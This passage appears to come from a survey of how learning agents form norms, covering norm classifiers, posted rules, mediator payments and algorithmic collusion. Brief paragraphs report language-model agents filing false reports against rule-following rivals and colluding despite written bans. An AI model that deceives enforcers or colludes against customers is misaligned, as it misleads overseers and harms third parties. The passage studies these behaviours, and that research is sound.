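In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat berries that grow at 384 sites in three colours. An agent can also replant a site in another colour, which earns it nothing directly. Eight agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight have the same preference for green. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) used an earlier version with 24 agents and five colours.

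At each step, an empty site produces a berry with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of sites of the same colour. Berries therefore ripen three times as fast when the whole map is one colour as when the colours are evenly mixed. The table gives the resulting yields per 1,000 steps, assuming agents eat berries as soon as they ripen and don't choose among colours.

| Sites | Berries | Total reward |
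|---|---|---|
| One third of each colour | 123 | 164 |
| All blue | 369 | 369 |
| All red or all green | 369 | 553 |

The agents have to agree on a colour, and some of them have to spend time planting while others eat. To show who has been planting and in which colour, the game gives each agent the colour it last planted, and an agent may turn grey when it eats. The chance of turning grey shrinks as one colour takes over the map. The researchers added this feature because agents had learned to keep recolouring plants just to avoid looking like free-riders.

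A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark on it. A second zap within 50 steps removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from it. Zapping is also a good way to get a rival away from a ripe berry, so the public record reflects both disapproval and competition for food.

The second game is a variant of Clean Up, the orchard game from the previous section, with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind outnumbers the other. If the agents clean both kinds equally, no apples grow, so cleaning helps only if most cleaners choose the same kind.

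### The bandwagon effect

Vinitsky and colleagues ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and Clean Up 10 times. For comparison, they trained ordinary policy-gradient learners, which could zap but had neither the classifier nor the intrinsic reward. In both games, groups with the Classifier Norm Model coordinated better and earned more than the ordinary learners. These earnings include the penalties from zaps but not the intrinsic reward, so they measure success in the original game.

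In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour covered more than half the sites on average, but the runs varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to the benefit. Under the ripening rule, a map with half its sites in one colour and a quarter in each of the others yields only 12.5% more berries than an even mixture. Most of the gain probably came from the runs in which one colour covered nearly the whole map.

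Agents with the model zapped others about as often as the comparison groups did in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up, but their targets differed. Relative to agents that had planted the dominant colour, grey agents and those that had planted the second most common colour were more likely to be zapped than they were without the model. An agent could therefore learn from its own losses which colour to plant.

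The researchers call this process a bandwagon effect. A pattern of zapping arises by chance while the agents are still exploring, the classifiers learn it, and the intrinsic reward leads all the agents to repeat it. The agents then change their planting to avoid zaps, which strengthens the pattern.

The experiments don't show what would happen if the designer withdrew the intrinsic reward, but the rules of Allelopathic Harvest suggest that the choice of colour could survive. On a map that is otherwise red, a single green site takes about 400,000 steps on average to produce a berry, while a red site takes about 1,000, so even an agent that prefers green gains almost nothing by planting it alone. But the map returns to a mixture of colours at the start of every episode, and the agents might leave the replanting to one another once nobody punished free-riders. In Clean Up, pollution also comes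 back during an episode, so agents have to keep cleaning.

### Conventions that nobody would have chosen

In some runs of Allelopathic Harvest, the agents settled on planting blue, which none of them prefers. Vinitsky and colleagues don't say how many runs did this, but their plots show a clear group of them. If agents happen to plant blue early and zap those who don't plant at all, the classifiers learn to classify blue planters as respectable, and the agents keep planting blue.

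A blue map still yields more than twice the reward of an even mixture, so the norm is useful. It is also wasteful, because if the group switched to red, the agents that prefer red would earn twice as much and those that prefer green would earn the same as before. During the switch, however, berries would ripen at only half the rate when the map was half blue and half red, and the first agents to plant red would risk being zapped for it.

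An arbitrary rule can also help agents learn. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied a foraging game in which some berries are poisonous but cause harm only after a delay. Agents did better when others punished them for eating these berries, because the punishment came sooner than the illness. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry made agents learn to punish and comply faster and more stably, and improved outcomes in the middle stages of learning. One plausible reason is that a second taboo gives agents more chances to practise punishing and complying.

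The same mechanism could establish a harmful norm, because the intrinsic reward does not measure whether a norm benefits anybody. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that their agents might settle on deeply unfair norms in some games. They regard this as realistic for a model of human society, but it is a serious drawback for a designer who wants the outcome to be good as well as stable.

### Freezing the norm and other variations

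The researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. They chose the cutoff by noting when the classifier's accuracy passed 90% in a trial run. After that, agents could still change how they behaved, but what counted as deserving punishment was fixed. A group that had settled on blue by then could no longer move away from it by relearning what to punish.

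Freezing the classifiers was necessary in Clean Up, the only game in which the researchers varied the design. When the classifiers kept learning, earnings rose quickly and then collapsed. The researchers offer two explanations. Once nearly everybody cooperates, accidental zaps mostly hit cooperators, so the classifiers may learn to label cooperation as disapproved behaviour. Alternatively, the classifiers may forget how to recognise free-riders once there are none left to learn from. Training weighted zaps and non-zaps equally, which makes the first explanation more likely, because a classifier trained this way flags whatever agents zap more often than average, even if they hardly zap at all.

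Two other variations reduced earnings less. Agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves earned less than agents with the full public record, but still more than the comparison group. Setting *α* and *β* both to 0.9, instead of this game's usual 1 and 2, lowered earnings slightly, but they again stayed above the comparison group's. This change mainly tests a smaller penalty for unjustified zaps, so it doesn't show that a much weaker reward would work. The researchers didn't give agents the classifier's prediction without the reward, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the public record from the effect of the reward for acting on it.

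This dependence on chosen numbers is one reason several of the same researchers later argued for a different approach. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) object that reward-based models of norms need payoffs that the modeller can rarely justify, even though small changes to those payoffs can reverse the result. In their theory, people complete patterns learned from their culture, in effect asking what a person like them does in such a situation. A sanction then matters partly because it shows onlookers what is appropriate.

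The objection applies to the Classifier Norm Model, whose rewards had to be five times as large in Clean Up as in Allelopathic Harvest. But the model already includes part of the alternative, because each agent's classifier learns from punishments that the agent neither gave nor received. A zap therefore hurts its target and also informs the whole group.

### An altar that displays the rule

In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024) choose the rule themselves instead of leaving it to chance. They use a version of Allelopathic Harvest with 16 agents, half of which prefer red berries and half green, and make red the approved colour. An "altar", a three-by-three patch of squares in the middle of the map, displays a red berry. When an agent steps on the altar, the image enters a memory slot that becomes part of the agent's observations.

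The environment also rewards enforcement. An agent loses 10 points for zapping another but gains 20 if the target broke the rule, for a net gain of 10. The researchers compared three conditions, and the target of a zap loses 10 points in all of them.

| Condition | Is the rule visible? | Zapping a red agent | Zapping any other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | There is no rule | 0 | 0 |
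| Hidden rule | No | −10 | +10 |
| Altar | Yes | −10 | +10 |

The agents learned independently through proximal policy optimisation, the method used in the fishery. Without a rule, they failed to agree on a colour. In both conditions with a rule, red covered more than 95% of the sites halfway through an episode. The payments alone were therefore enough to select the colour, and the altar helped in other ways.

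Groups with the altar earned more throughout training and reached a given share of red sites sooner. Nearly all their agents planted red, while the hidden-rule groups still contained several free-riders and agents that planted other colours. Unjustified punishment declined in both conditions. Justified punishment increased with the altar but died away under the hidden rule. *Altared Environments* doesn't state how many runs each condition had, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

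The researchers left the rewards for punishing out of the reported scores but counted the targets' losses, so each justified zap lowers the group's score by 10, the value of five to ten berries. The altar groups scored higher even though they punished more, so they must have gathered enough extra berries to make up for those losses.

However, some of the rise in justified punishment may have come from agents zapping neighbours that had planted red a moment earlier. An agent can turn grey simply because it has just eaten, and anyone who zaps a grey agent earns 10 points. The counts don't separate these zaps from punishment of agents that never plant.

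It is also unclear whether the agents used the altar. It showed red in every episode, and the rewards also favoured red, so an agent could learn to zap everyone who wasn't red without ever looking at the altar. Changing the approved colour between episodes would help to settle this, because agents could then learn the colour quickly only from the altar. A second condition, in which the altar showed an irrelevant picture, would check whether the memory slot itself affected learning. Trivedi and colleagues leave changing rules to future work.

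To copy the method, a designer would need an environment that can detect violations, because it has to determine which punishments to reward. Such an environment could also penalise violators directly. Rewarding other agents for punishing makes more sense where they can see violations that the designer can't, but then the designer needs another way to check that a punishment was justified.

### A rule as a signal for those who punish

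The theoretical case for posted rules starts from the fact that the threat of punishment can sustain many different cooperative outcomes when patient players repeat a game indefinitely. The players have to agree on what to punish, and *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) treats this choice as a separate "sanction game". Each strategy in that game classifies actions as punishable or permitted.

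A classification institution, such as a court, a chief or an altar, announces one classification *C* to everybody. Let *v<sub>i</sub>* be the cost that player *i* bears in the sanction game, given its own classification and the one that all the others use. For a single announced rule, the institution coordinates the players if

$$v_i(C, C) \le v_i(C', C) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } C'.$$

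The inequality means that a player can't do better by punishing according to a private standard while everybody else follows the announced one. (The paper prints it the other way round, although it defines *v* as a cost.) Sarkar and colleagues describe this as a correlated equilibrium, with the announcement in the role of the traffic light. Agents don't have to agree on which rule is best, as long as each expects the others to enforce the announced one.

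Like the public signals in the introduction, the announcement can only select among rules that would be stable without it. Punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off, and Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that agents need some incentive to do it.

The altar experiment provides that incentive through rewards that don't depend on what other agents do, so it no longer tests the theory. An agent always gains 10 by zapping a violator and loses 10 by zapping a red agent. Since only one way of punishing is rewarded, the agents have no coordination problem when they punish, and the altar can at most help them discover the rewards sooner. The Classifier Norm Model is closer to the sanction game, since an agent's reward for punishing depends on what the rest of the group punishes and many standards can sustain themselves. But it has no institution to announce a standard. An altar whose colour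 changes between episodes, combined with a reward for punishing as the group does, would show whether a posted rule can select among standards.

In their own experiments, Sarkar and colleagues ask a narrower question: whether a newcomer can tell which institution a community obeys. The newcomer, an agent built on the language model GPT-4, joins a farming village where agents choose among five fruits and one or more chieftains announce which fruit to harvest. The other villagers follow fixed programs and criticise anyone who departs from their practice.

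An agent with the "normative module" predicts whether the community would criticise an action it is considering, and whether each chieftain would. It then gives more weight to chieftains whose judgments match the community's. In a village of five that ignored its only chieftain, the agent with the module almost entirely stopped picking the chieftain's fruit, while an agent without the module often kept picking it. With only one other villager, the agent with the module also tended to follow the chieftain. Where the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains, it picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time.

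The researchers repeated each trial three times. They told the agents that the village does better if everyone harvests the same fruit, but didn't build this into the payoffs, so the results measure conformity, not welfare. Because the other villagers never change, the experiment can't show how a chieftain gains authority.

### Unwritten and written rules for language models

More recent language models still struggle to work out a norm from seeing other agents punished. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer among other agents in settings such as a café or a post office, with 6 to 10 agents in all. The community follows one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as a particular shape of queue or a forbidden exit. A red cross appears on any agent that breaks the norm, so all punishments are public and immediate. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking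 the norm.

The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, managed this in 55.3% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%. For norms about queues and other coordination, it rose from 20.8% to 91.7%. The model could usually follow the rules once it knew them, which is stronger evidence than the altar experiment that a readable rule is valuable. Li and colleagues also trained conventional Q-learning networks separately on each norm for a million steps, and these succeeded in at most 12.7% of episodes.

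The language models learned mostly from their own violations. Their beliefs about the norm improved less after they saw another agent punished and hardly at all after they saw agents behave acceptably. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this belief without being punished, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave it up only after being punished itself. A public record is of little use to agents that learn only from their own entries in it, a weakness the Classifier Norm Model avoids by training on every agent's entries.

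Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model to choose permitted actions and judge the actions of others. Its score on norms it hadn't seen rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

An agent that knows a rule may still break it when doing so is profitable. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which pairs of language-model firms repeatedly decided how much to produce. Adding a written ban on collusion to the firms' instructions brought no reliable improvement. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules, compared with 5.6% of 90 runs in which a separate program enforced published rules with sanctions. In NormGym, by contrast, a model that knew the norm could nearly always complete its task without breaking it, and was penalized if it did break it.

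Letting agents enforce the rules themselves carries a further risk, because an agent can punish a rival to get ahead. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned language-model agents filed false reports against competitors that had followed the rules. They also found that tracking each agent's reliability over time made such abuse less effective. The Classifier Norm Model has no comparable safeguard, because it records a zap fired to win a berry the same way as one fired at a free-rider.

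## Payments by an outside party that steer learners to a chosen outcome

In the altar experiment, the environment rewarded every justified punishment throughout training. These rewards cost nothing in a simulation, but a regulator or platform that pays agents with different owners spends real money. It would prefer to stop paying once the agents have settled on the outcome it wants. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) shows when that is possible. In the paper's model, an outside party called the mediator watches the agents play and adds payments to what they earn, but it can't change how they learn.

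### The steering problem

The players repeat a game for *T* rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The mediator knows the game and chooses a target Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Before each round, it sets how much it will pay each player for each outcome. These payments can't be negative.

The players learn from the sum of payoff and payment. The only assumption about them is that they are no-regret learners whose regret stays below a known bound *R*(*T*), which grows more slowly than *T*. The mediator succeeds if two quantities approach 0 as *T* grows:

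- the average payment that each player receives per round
- the directness gap, which adds up the differences between how often each outcome occurs and how often it should. If the players reach the target in 90% of rounds, the gap is 0.2, because the target occurs 10 percentage points too rarely and other outcomes 10 points too often.

Only payments that the mediator actually makes count toward the average. It can offer a large sum for an outcome that rarely happens.

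A fixed total budget can't guarantee successful steering, however large. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game that has two equilibria, where a mediator with a total budget of *B* tries to move the players out of the worse one. For the first *B*² rounds, the players choose any equilibrium of the game with payments. After that, they play the worse equilibrium whenever the mediator's offers leave it stable. When the offers make it unstable, they switch for that round to an outcome that costs the mediator more than 1/2. The budget covers at most 2*B* such rounds, so the players spend all but *B*² + 2*B* rounds in the worse equilibrium. Their regret over *T* rounds never exceeds 2√*T*, which is low enough for them to count as no-regret learners.

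The players in the proof behave as if they wanted to drain the budget, and ordinary learners may be easier to steer. In the Stag Hunt, a temporary bonus can move learners past the threshold permanently. The proof shows that no fixed budget works for every no-regret learner, but a fixed budget may be enough for a particular learner that the mediator understands well.

### A payment that stops by itself

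For games with a single move, the mediator pays nothing to a player who departs from the target action. A player who takes it gets a small bonus *α* if everybody else does too, and 1 + *α* if somebody else doesn't. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that player *i* takes its target action, the expected payment is

$$p_i = q_i\left(\alpha + 1 - \prod_{j\neq i} q_j\right).$$

Because no payoff exceeds 1, the larger payment covers any loss a player suffers when others depart from their target actions. The target action is then better than any alternative by at least *α*, whatever the others do.

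A smaller payment is enough in the standard Stag Hunt, where a player who hunts stag alone earns 3 less than by hunting hare. If the mediator makes up this loss and adds a bonus of 0.1 for hunting stag, a player earns the following amounts.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 | 0 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

Hunting stag is now better whatever the other player does, so the threshold of 3/4 disappears. If one player switches to stag first, the mediator pays it 3.1 per round until its partner follows. Once both hunt stag, the make-up payment stops and the mediator pays each player only 0.1. The offer to lone stag hunters stays open, but it costs the mediator money only if one player stops hunting stag.

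In this game, the mediator could pay the bonus only to a player who hunts stag alone, because when both hunt stag, each already prefers the payoff of 4 to the 3 from switching. The general rule includes a bonus at the target because in some Nash equilibria a player has another action with the same payoff, and without the bonus a no-regret learner could drift to that action.

Learners that never stop exploring don't meet the no-regret assumption, and they would keep triggering the make-up payment. If each player takes a random action in 5% of rounds, it hunts hare in 2.5% of all rounds, however long it trains. Each player would then hunt stag alone in about 2.4% of rounds, and the mediator would pay each player about 0.08 per round on average to cover those cases.

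### How fast the average payment falls

A larger bonus *α* makes the players learn the target sooner but costs the outside party more once they have learned it.

1. A player loses at least *α* whenever it departs from the target action. These losses add up to regret, so a limit on regret also limits how often players depart. With *n* players and *ε* = 4*nR*(*T*)/*T*, their average departure rates add up to at most *ε*/*α*.
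2. The directness gap is at most twice this combined rate, or 2*ε*/*α*.
3. The average payment to a player is at most *α* for the bonus plus *ε*/*α* for the make-up payments.

Setting *α* to √*ε* balances these terms and limits both the gap and the average payment to 2√*ε*. The theorem includes a factor of 4 in *ε*, but the proof leaves it out. A factor of this kind is needed because the paper measures regret relative to the largest possible reward, which payments can raise from 1 to 3.

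For two players whose regret is at most √*T*, the bound after a million rounds is about 18% of the largest payoff. Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The total payment keeps growing even though the average falls. Under this bound, the mediator could have paid each player up to about 179,000 times the largest payoff after a million rounds.

The mediator can keep its average payment much lower in the Stag Hunt. If it pays lone stag hunters 4 points and joint hunters nothing, hunting stag beats hunting hare by one point whatever the other player does. By the same reasoning as before, the average payment after a million rounds is then at most about 0.03 points, compared with a limit of 0.72 under the general rule.

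### Games with several moves

In a game with several moves, a strategy also specifies what a player would do in situations that never arise. If the mediator can see the players' full strategies, it can compensate each player as if the others had followed the target, and its bounds fall at the same rate as before. If it sees only the moves actually played, no fixed limit on the payment per round is enough to steer the players in every game.

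Zhang and colleagues show this with an *n*-player version of the Stag Hunt. Usually, one randomly chosen player acts alone and gets 1/2 for hare and 0 for stag. With probability 1/(*n* + 1), all the players act in turn instead, starting with a random one. Each then gets 1 if all choose stag and 0 otherwise. Players can't tell which situation they are in.

If everybody chooses hare, the mediator could reward stag when a player acts alone, but this payment would never stop, because players act alone just as often after everybody has switched to stag. The mediator's only other opportunity is to reward a player who goes first in the group and chooses stag when the next player chooses hare. This happens only 1/*n* as often as the player acts alone, so the payment has to exceed *n*/2 to outweigh the 1/2 from hare. With enough players, the required payment exceeds any fixed limit.

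The mediator can still succeed if the limit rises with the number of rounds, *T*. The mediator pays everyone *α* when all follow the target. When someone doesn't, it pays a larger amount, *P*, to those who did. If regret is of order √*T*, *P* grows like *T*<sup>1/8</sup> and the bound on average payments falls like *T*<sup>−1/8</sup>, so halving that bound takes 256 times as many rounds.

The experiments suggest this is pessimistic. With a standard learning algorithm for games such as poker, a *P* of 8 or less was usually enough to bring the players to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. In a sequential Stag Hunt, learners from three of the four illustrated starting points reached the worst equilibrium without payments, but reached the best one with payments that faded toward zero.

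### Adding recommendations

Payments alone can't steer players to every equilibrium in which they randomise. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose the same action and −1 if they don't, while a third person loses 10 whenever the two match. The best equilibrium for the three together is for the two players to choose at random. But the two can always match without regret, and the outside party would have to keep paying to prevent it.

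Private recommendations, like the instructions to the drivers in Chicken, remove this limit if the mediator steers players toward obeying them. Every correlated equilibrium then becomes an equilibrium in which everybody obeys, so the same payment rules apply. It is no longer stable for everybody to ignore the signal, as it was with the wireless channels, because the mediator compensates a player who obeys while others don't.

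### Outcomes that need permanent payments

*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less favourable result because its mediator may choose any outcome, even one that isn't an equilibrium. In the paper's investment game, two players decide whether to invest without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. The mediator knows and can send a public signal. A player gets *z* for investing alone, *z* + *y* if both invest, and 0 for not investing, where *y* is positive in good conditions and negative in bad ones.

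Suppose *z* is 0.2, and *y* is 0.1 or −0.9 with equal probability. If both invest, each gets 0.3 in good conditions and −0.7 in bad ones, or −0.2 on average. The mediator wants both to invest every time. It can reveal the conditions, hide them or give partial hints, but no signal changes the average payoff from always investing. Players who always invest would earn more by never investing, so no-regret learners won't keep investing every time. An honest signal would make joint investment stable only in good conditions.

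Vanishing payments don't help either. The mediator can promise to compensate anyone who invests alone, as in the Stag Hunt, but here lone investors already do well. When both invest, each would gain 0.2 on average by pulling out, and only a payment to joint investors can offset that gain. Joint investment is the target, so the mediator has to make this payment every round.

Yorulmaz and colleagues derive a constant payment *M* that makes investing the better choice even in bad conditions. Their equation requires *M* > −(*z* + *y*), with *y* at its bad-conditions value, so *M* must exceed 0.7 in the example. Their text instead gives the condition as *M* > *z* + *y*, which any payment would meet when that sum is negative. If the signal reveals nothing, the players respond to their average payoffs, and any payment above 0.2 is enough. Withholding information can therefore reduce the payment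 needed here, but information can't replace the payment entirely.

The researchers also use information to give the learners a head start. Before the repeated game, the mediator announces how its signals will depend on conditions, and the players work out a joint response to start from. This improves the bound on the directness gap by a constant factor but doesn't change how quickly the gap shrinks with more rounds. In simulations averaged over 50 runs, learners with the head start did better than those without it. But in both simulated games, investing was worthwhile on average without any payment, so the simulations don't test whether permanent payments are necessary.

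The two groups' results are consistent. To sustain any outcome, the mediator has to pay each player at least what that player would gain by deviating. At a Nash equilibrium that gain is zero or less, so the mediator needs to pay only while players are still learning or when somebody deviates. Mutual cooperation in the introduction's one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma isn't an equilibrium. Sustaining it takes 2 per player in every round, because a player gets 5 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating. In the two-household example, an outside party would have to pay the household that waits at least $50 a day, even though its waiting saves the two households $200 in total.

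These permanent payments are necessary only because the mediator can't fine anybody. A fine of more than 2 for defecting would also sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody would pay it once everyone cooperated.

### When the mediator doesn't know what players want

A mediator that knows the rules of a game may not know how much each player values its outcomes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, developed the first algorithm that steers arbitrary no-regret learners without this knowledge. The algorithm infers their payoffs from how they respond to payments. Suppose a player's partner always hunts hare. If the player keeps hunting hare when offered 2 to hunt stag but switches when offered 4, then hunting hare must be worth between 2 and 4 more to it than hunting stag alone. Further offers can narrow the range.

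*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with several moves in which the mediator sees only what happened. While play continues, the algorithm estimates the players' payoffs, computes the correlated equilibrium that is best for the mediator, and steers the players toward it. The bound on the directness gap falls roughly like *T*<sup>−1/4</sup> and the bound on average payments like *T*<sup>−1/8</sup>. The 2023 work on steering left this combination as an open problem, even for a mediator that knows the payoffs.

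Yorulmaz and Başar also reduce the number of rounds needed to learn a single-move game. For two players with two actions each, their formula gives about a thousandth as many rounds as the earlier formula, although both leave out constant factors.

Both this method and the earlier one require more than low overall regret. The mediator labels each round with a context, and every player must keep a separate learning record for each label and have no regret within each. A player that treats all rounds alike could have no regret overall and still fail this condition.

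In another line of work, from control theory, the planner can charge agents as well as pay them. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) consider agents that choose a quantity, such as how much electricity to use, and whose costs depend only on their own choice. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), they extend the method to agents whose costs also depend on one another's choices.

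Suppose a household's cost of using *x* units is (*x* − 10)², so it would choose 10, but the planner wants it to use 6. If the planner charges 8 for each unit above 6 and pays 8 for each unit below, the household's best choice is exactly 6. At that point neither pays the other, so the planner spends nothing to sustain an outcome that would not be an equilibrium without the scheme. But the household now has a cost of 16 instead of 0, so it would leave the scheme if it could.

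Since the planner doesn't know the household's costs, it tries random rates, estimates the costs from the responses, and then uses these estimates to set the rate. It returns to random rates only when it has too little information for the number of rounds played. In the extended version, the number of rounds with random rates can grow as slowly as √*t* log *t* over *t* rounds, so their share of all rounds shrinks.

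The method assumes that the agents' game has only one equilibrium, which avoids the problem of equilibrium selection but rules out the Stag Hunt. It also assumes that agents play that equilibrium immediately in every round, that their preferences stay fixed, and that the planner knows the general form of their cost functions. The model excludes the possibility that a household that knew how the planner set rates might respond falsely to get a better one.

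Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, apply a similar approach to settings where today's actions affect tomorrow's conditions, as with pollution that crosses borders. They prove that the average loss relative to the best outcome and the average net payment both approach zero, so charges to some agents eventually balance payments to others. The guaranteed convergence slows sharply as more variables are needed to describe the environment. With the trial schedule that gives the best bounds, halving the bound on the average net payment takes about 64 times as many seasons with one variable and about 4 million times as many with five. The agents must again play the exact equilibrium each season, and the researchers tested the method only in simulation.

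### Agents that pay one another

Earlier work had already tried to do without an outside party. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, let agents learn how to reward one another. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles such rewards badly because a gift may change the recipient's behaviour only many episodes later, when the giver no longer connects the two. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each agent a second neural network that sets its rewards to others. Training repeats three steps:

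1. The agents play an episode and collect rewards from the game and from one another.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase the total it receives.
3. The agents play again with their new policies. Each giver calculates how its rewards changed the others' policies and, through them, its own payoff from the game. It then adjusts its second network, with a penalty for the amount it gives away.

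One test of this was a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave and earn 10. Ordinary learners never managed this, and agents that could give rewards as an ordinary action succeeded only in some runs. Agents with the new method came close to the best possible total of 9, and to the best total of 8 in a three-player version where two had to pull the lever. In a small version of Clean Up, one agent learned to clean the river while the other collected apples and rewarded it for cleaning.

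At the end of training, the agents in Escape Room were still rewarding whoever pulled the lever. Without the reward, an agent only loses by pulling it, so this division of labour isn't an equilibrium of the original game and needs permanent payments.

Learned rewards can also serve the giver at the group's expense. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents using the method learned to cooperate. When an agent using it played against an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself, and their total payoff was about −3 instead of −2. The method also requires an agent to observe or estimate what the others see, do and earn, so it can't be used where payoffs must stay private.

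In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), each user has a no-regret agent, and the user rather than the agent chooses what the agent will pay other agents. A game is stable for a given set of agents if no user gains by introducing payments when nobody else does. A Stag Hunt isn't stable for agents that would otherwise settle on hare. One user could promise the other agent 3.1 whenever it hunts stag alone. Stag would then be that agent's better choice whatever the user's own agent did, so the user's agent would learn to hunt stag too. The user would earn 4 instead of 3 as the payments fell toward zero.

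## Firms that learn to collude from public market signals

In most of the cases so far, coordination within a group does little harm to anyone outside it. But when agents choose prices or output for competing firms, their coordination raises prices for customers. Economists call this tacit collusion when firms keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. To do this, firms have to notice when a rival stops coordinating, and public market data make that easier.

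### How memory can keep prices high

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. Each chooses a whole number of units, and the price is 12 minus their total output. This is a form of Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities rather than prices. The table shows their profits, with the row firm's first.

| | Other makes 3 | Other makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Make 3** | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
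| **Make 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

If the firms meet once, both making 4 units is a Nash equilibrium, with a price of 4. If both make 3 units, the price rises to 6 and each firm earns 2 more. Buyers get six units instead of eight, and their gain from trade (what the units are worth to them minus what they pay) falls from 32 to 18, a loss of 14 compared with the firms' combined gain of 4.

In a repeated game, the firms can sustain the higher price if both produce 3 and respond to any deviation by both producing 4 for the next two rounds before returning to 3. A firm that cheats gains 2 in profit at once and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so cheating is unprofitable if the discount factor *δ* satisfies *δ* + *δ*² > 1, or *δ* above about 0.62. With three punishment rounds, *δ* above about 0.54 is enough. The loss from a single punishment round never outweighs the gain, however patient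 the firms are.

Firms that remember only one round need a harsher punishment. If both produce 5 after any departure, each earns 10 in that round instead of 18, and a *δ* above 1/4 is enough to sustain collusion. Firms with no memory can't punish departures.

### What pricing algorithms learn

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that algorithms can reach high prices by themselves. Pairs of Q-learners chose among 15 prices and saw both firms' prices from the previous round. Their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Most of this gain disappeared when the algorithms had no memory or gave little weight to the future. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a round, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned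 to the old level. The researchers took this as evidence that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) again reports high prices, in 1,024 such trained pairs, but disputes that punishment explains them. In 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price increase, which it had no reason to punish. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible combination of previous prices, so they would have returned after any disturbance.

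A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, which is consistent with partners punishing price cuts. But an agent that planned the best possible series of prices against its partner could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the agents stopped exploring before they found these more profitable strategies.

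That figure is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, in which both algorithms played best responses in about half the runs and gave up only 0.2% of profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only single-step deviations, but Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's strategy. Training also matters, since the average gain from the best deviation was 10.4% in five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in 2020.

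The high prices also depended on which partner an agent faced. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measure prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). Prices reached 0.67 when agents played the partners they had trained with, but only 0.13 when they played partners from other pairs with learning switched off. All the agents could read the price history, but each pair had learned its own way of responding to it.

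### A learning process that selects among equilibria

These experiments show what one algorithm tends to do, but they do not establish a general rule for which equilibrium it selects. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) prove such a rule for a different learning process. This process extends Yang and Wu's method, in which players with low payoffs experiment more, to games with many rounds and imperfect observation.

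Each firm has a belief about how its rivals will act in every situation. Learning takes place in long blocks of rounds called epochs, each with four steps:

1. The firms play with fixed policies and record what they observe.
2. Each firm, with a fixed probability, tests whether its belief fits its records.
3. A firm whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A firm whose belief passes usually keeps it, but sometimes explores by drawing a new one anyway.
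4. Each firm switches to a policy that is close to the best response to its current belief.

After a passed test, a firm explores with probability

$$\xi^{\,f(V)},$$

where *V* is the total discounted profit the firm expects, *f* is an increasing function chosen by the designer, and *ξ* is a number between 0 and 1. Wang and Wu call *f*(*V*) the transformed value. The higher it is, the less the firm explores.

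In the two-firm example, let *f*(*V*) be a tenth of the average profit per round, and let *ξ* be 0.01. A firm that earns 16 per round explores after about one in 1,600 passed tests, and a firm that earns 18 explores after about one in 4,000. If *ξ* is 0.0001, both firms explore far less, but the less profitable firm explores 6.3 times as often as the other, compared with 2.5 times when *ξ* is 0.01.

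An outcome is stochastically stable if the process still spends a positive share of its time there as *ξ* approaches 0 and exploration and testing errors become extremely rare. Joint hare hunting in the introduction's noisy Stag Hunt is an example.

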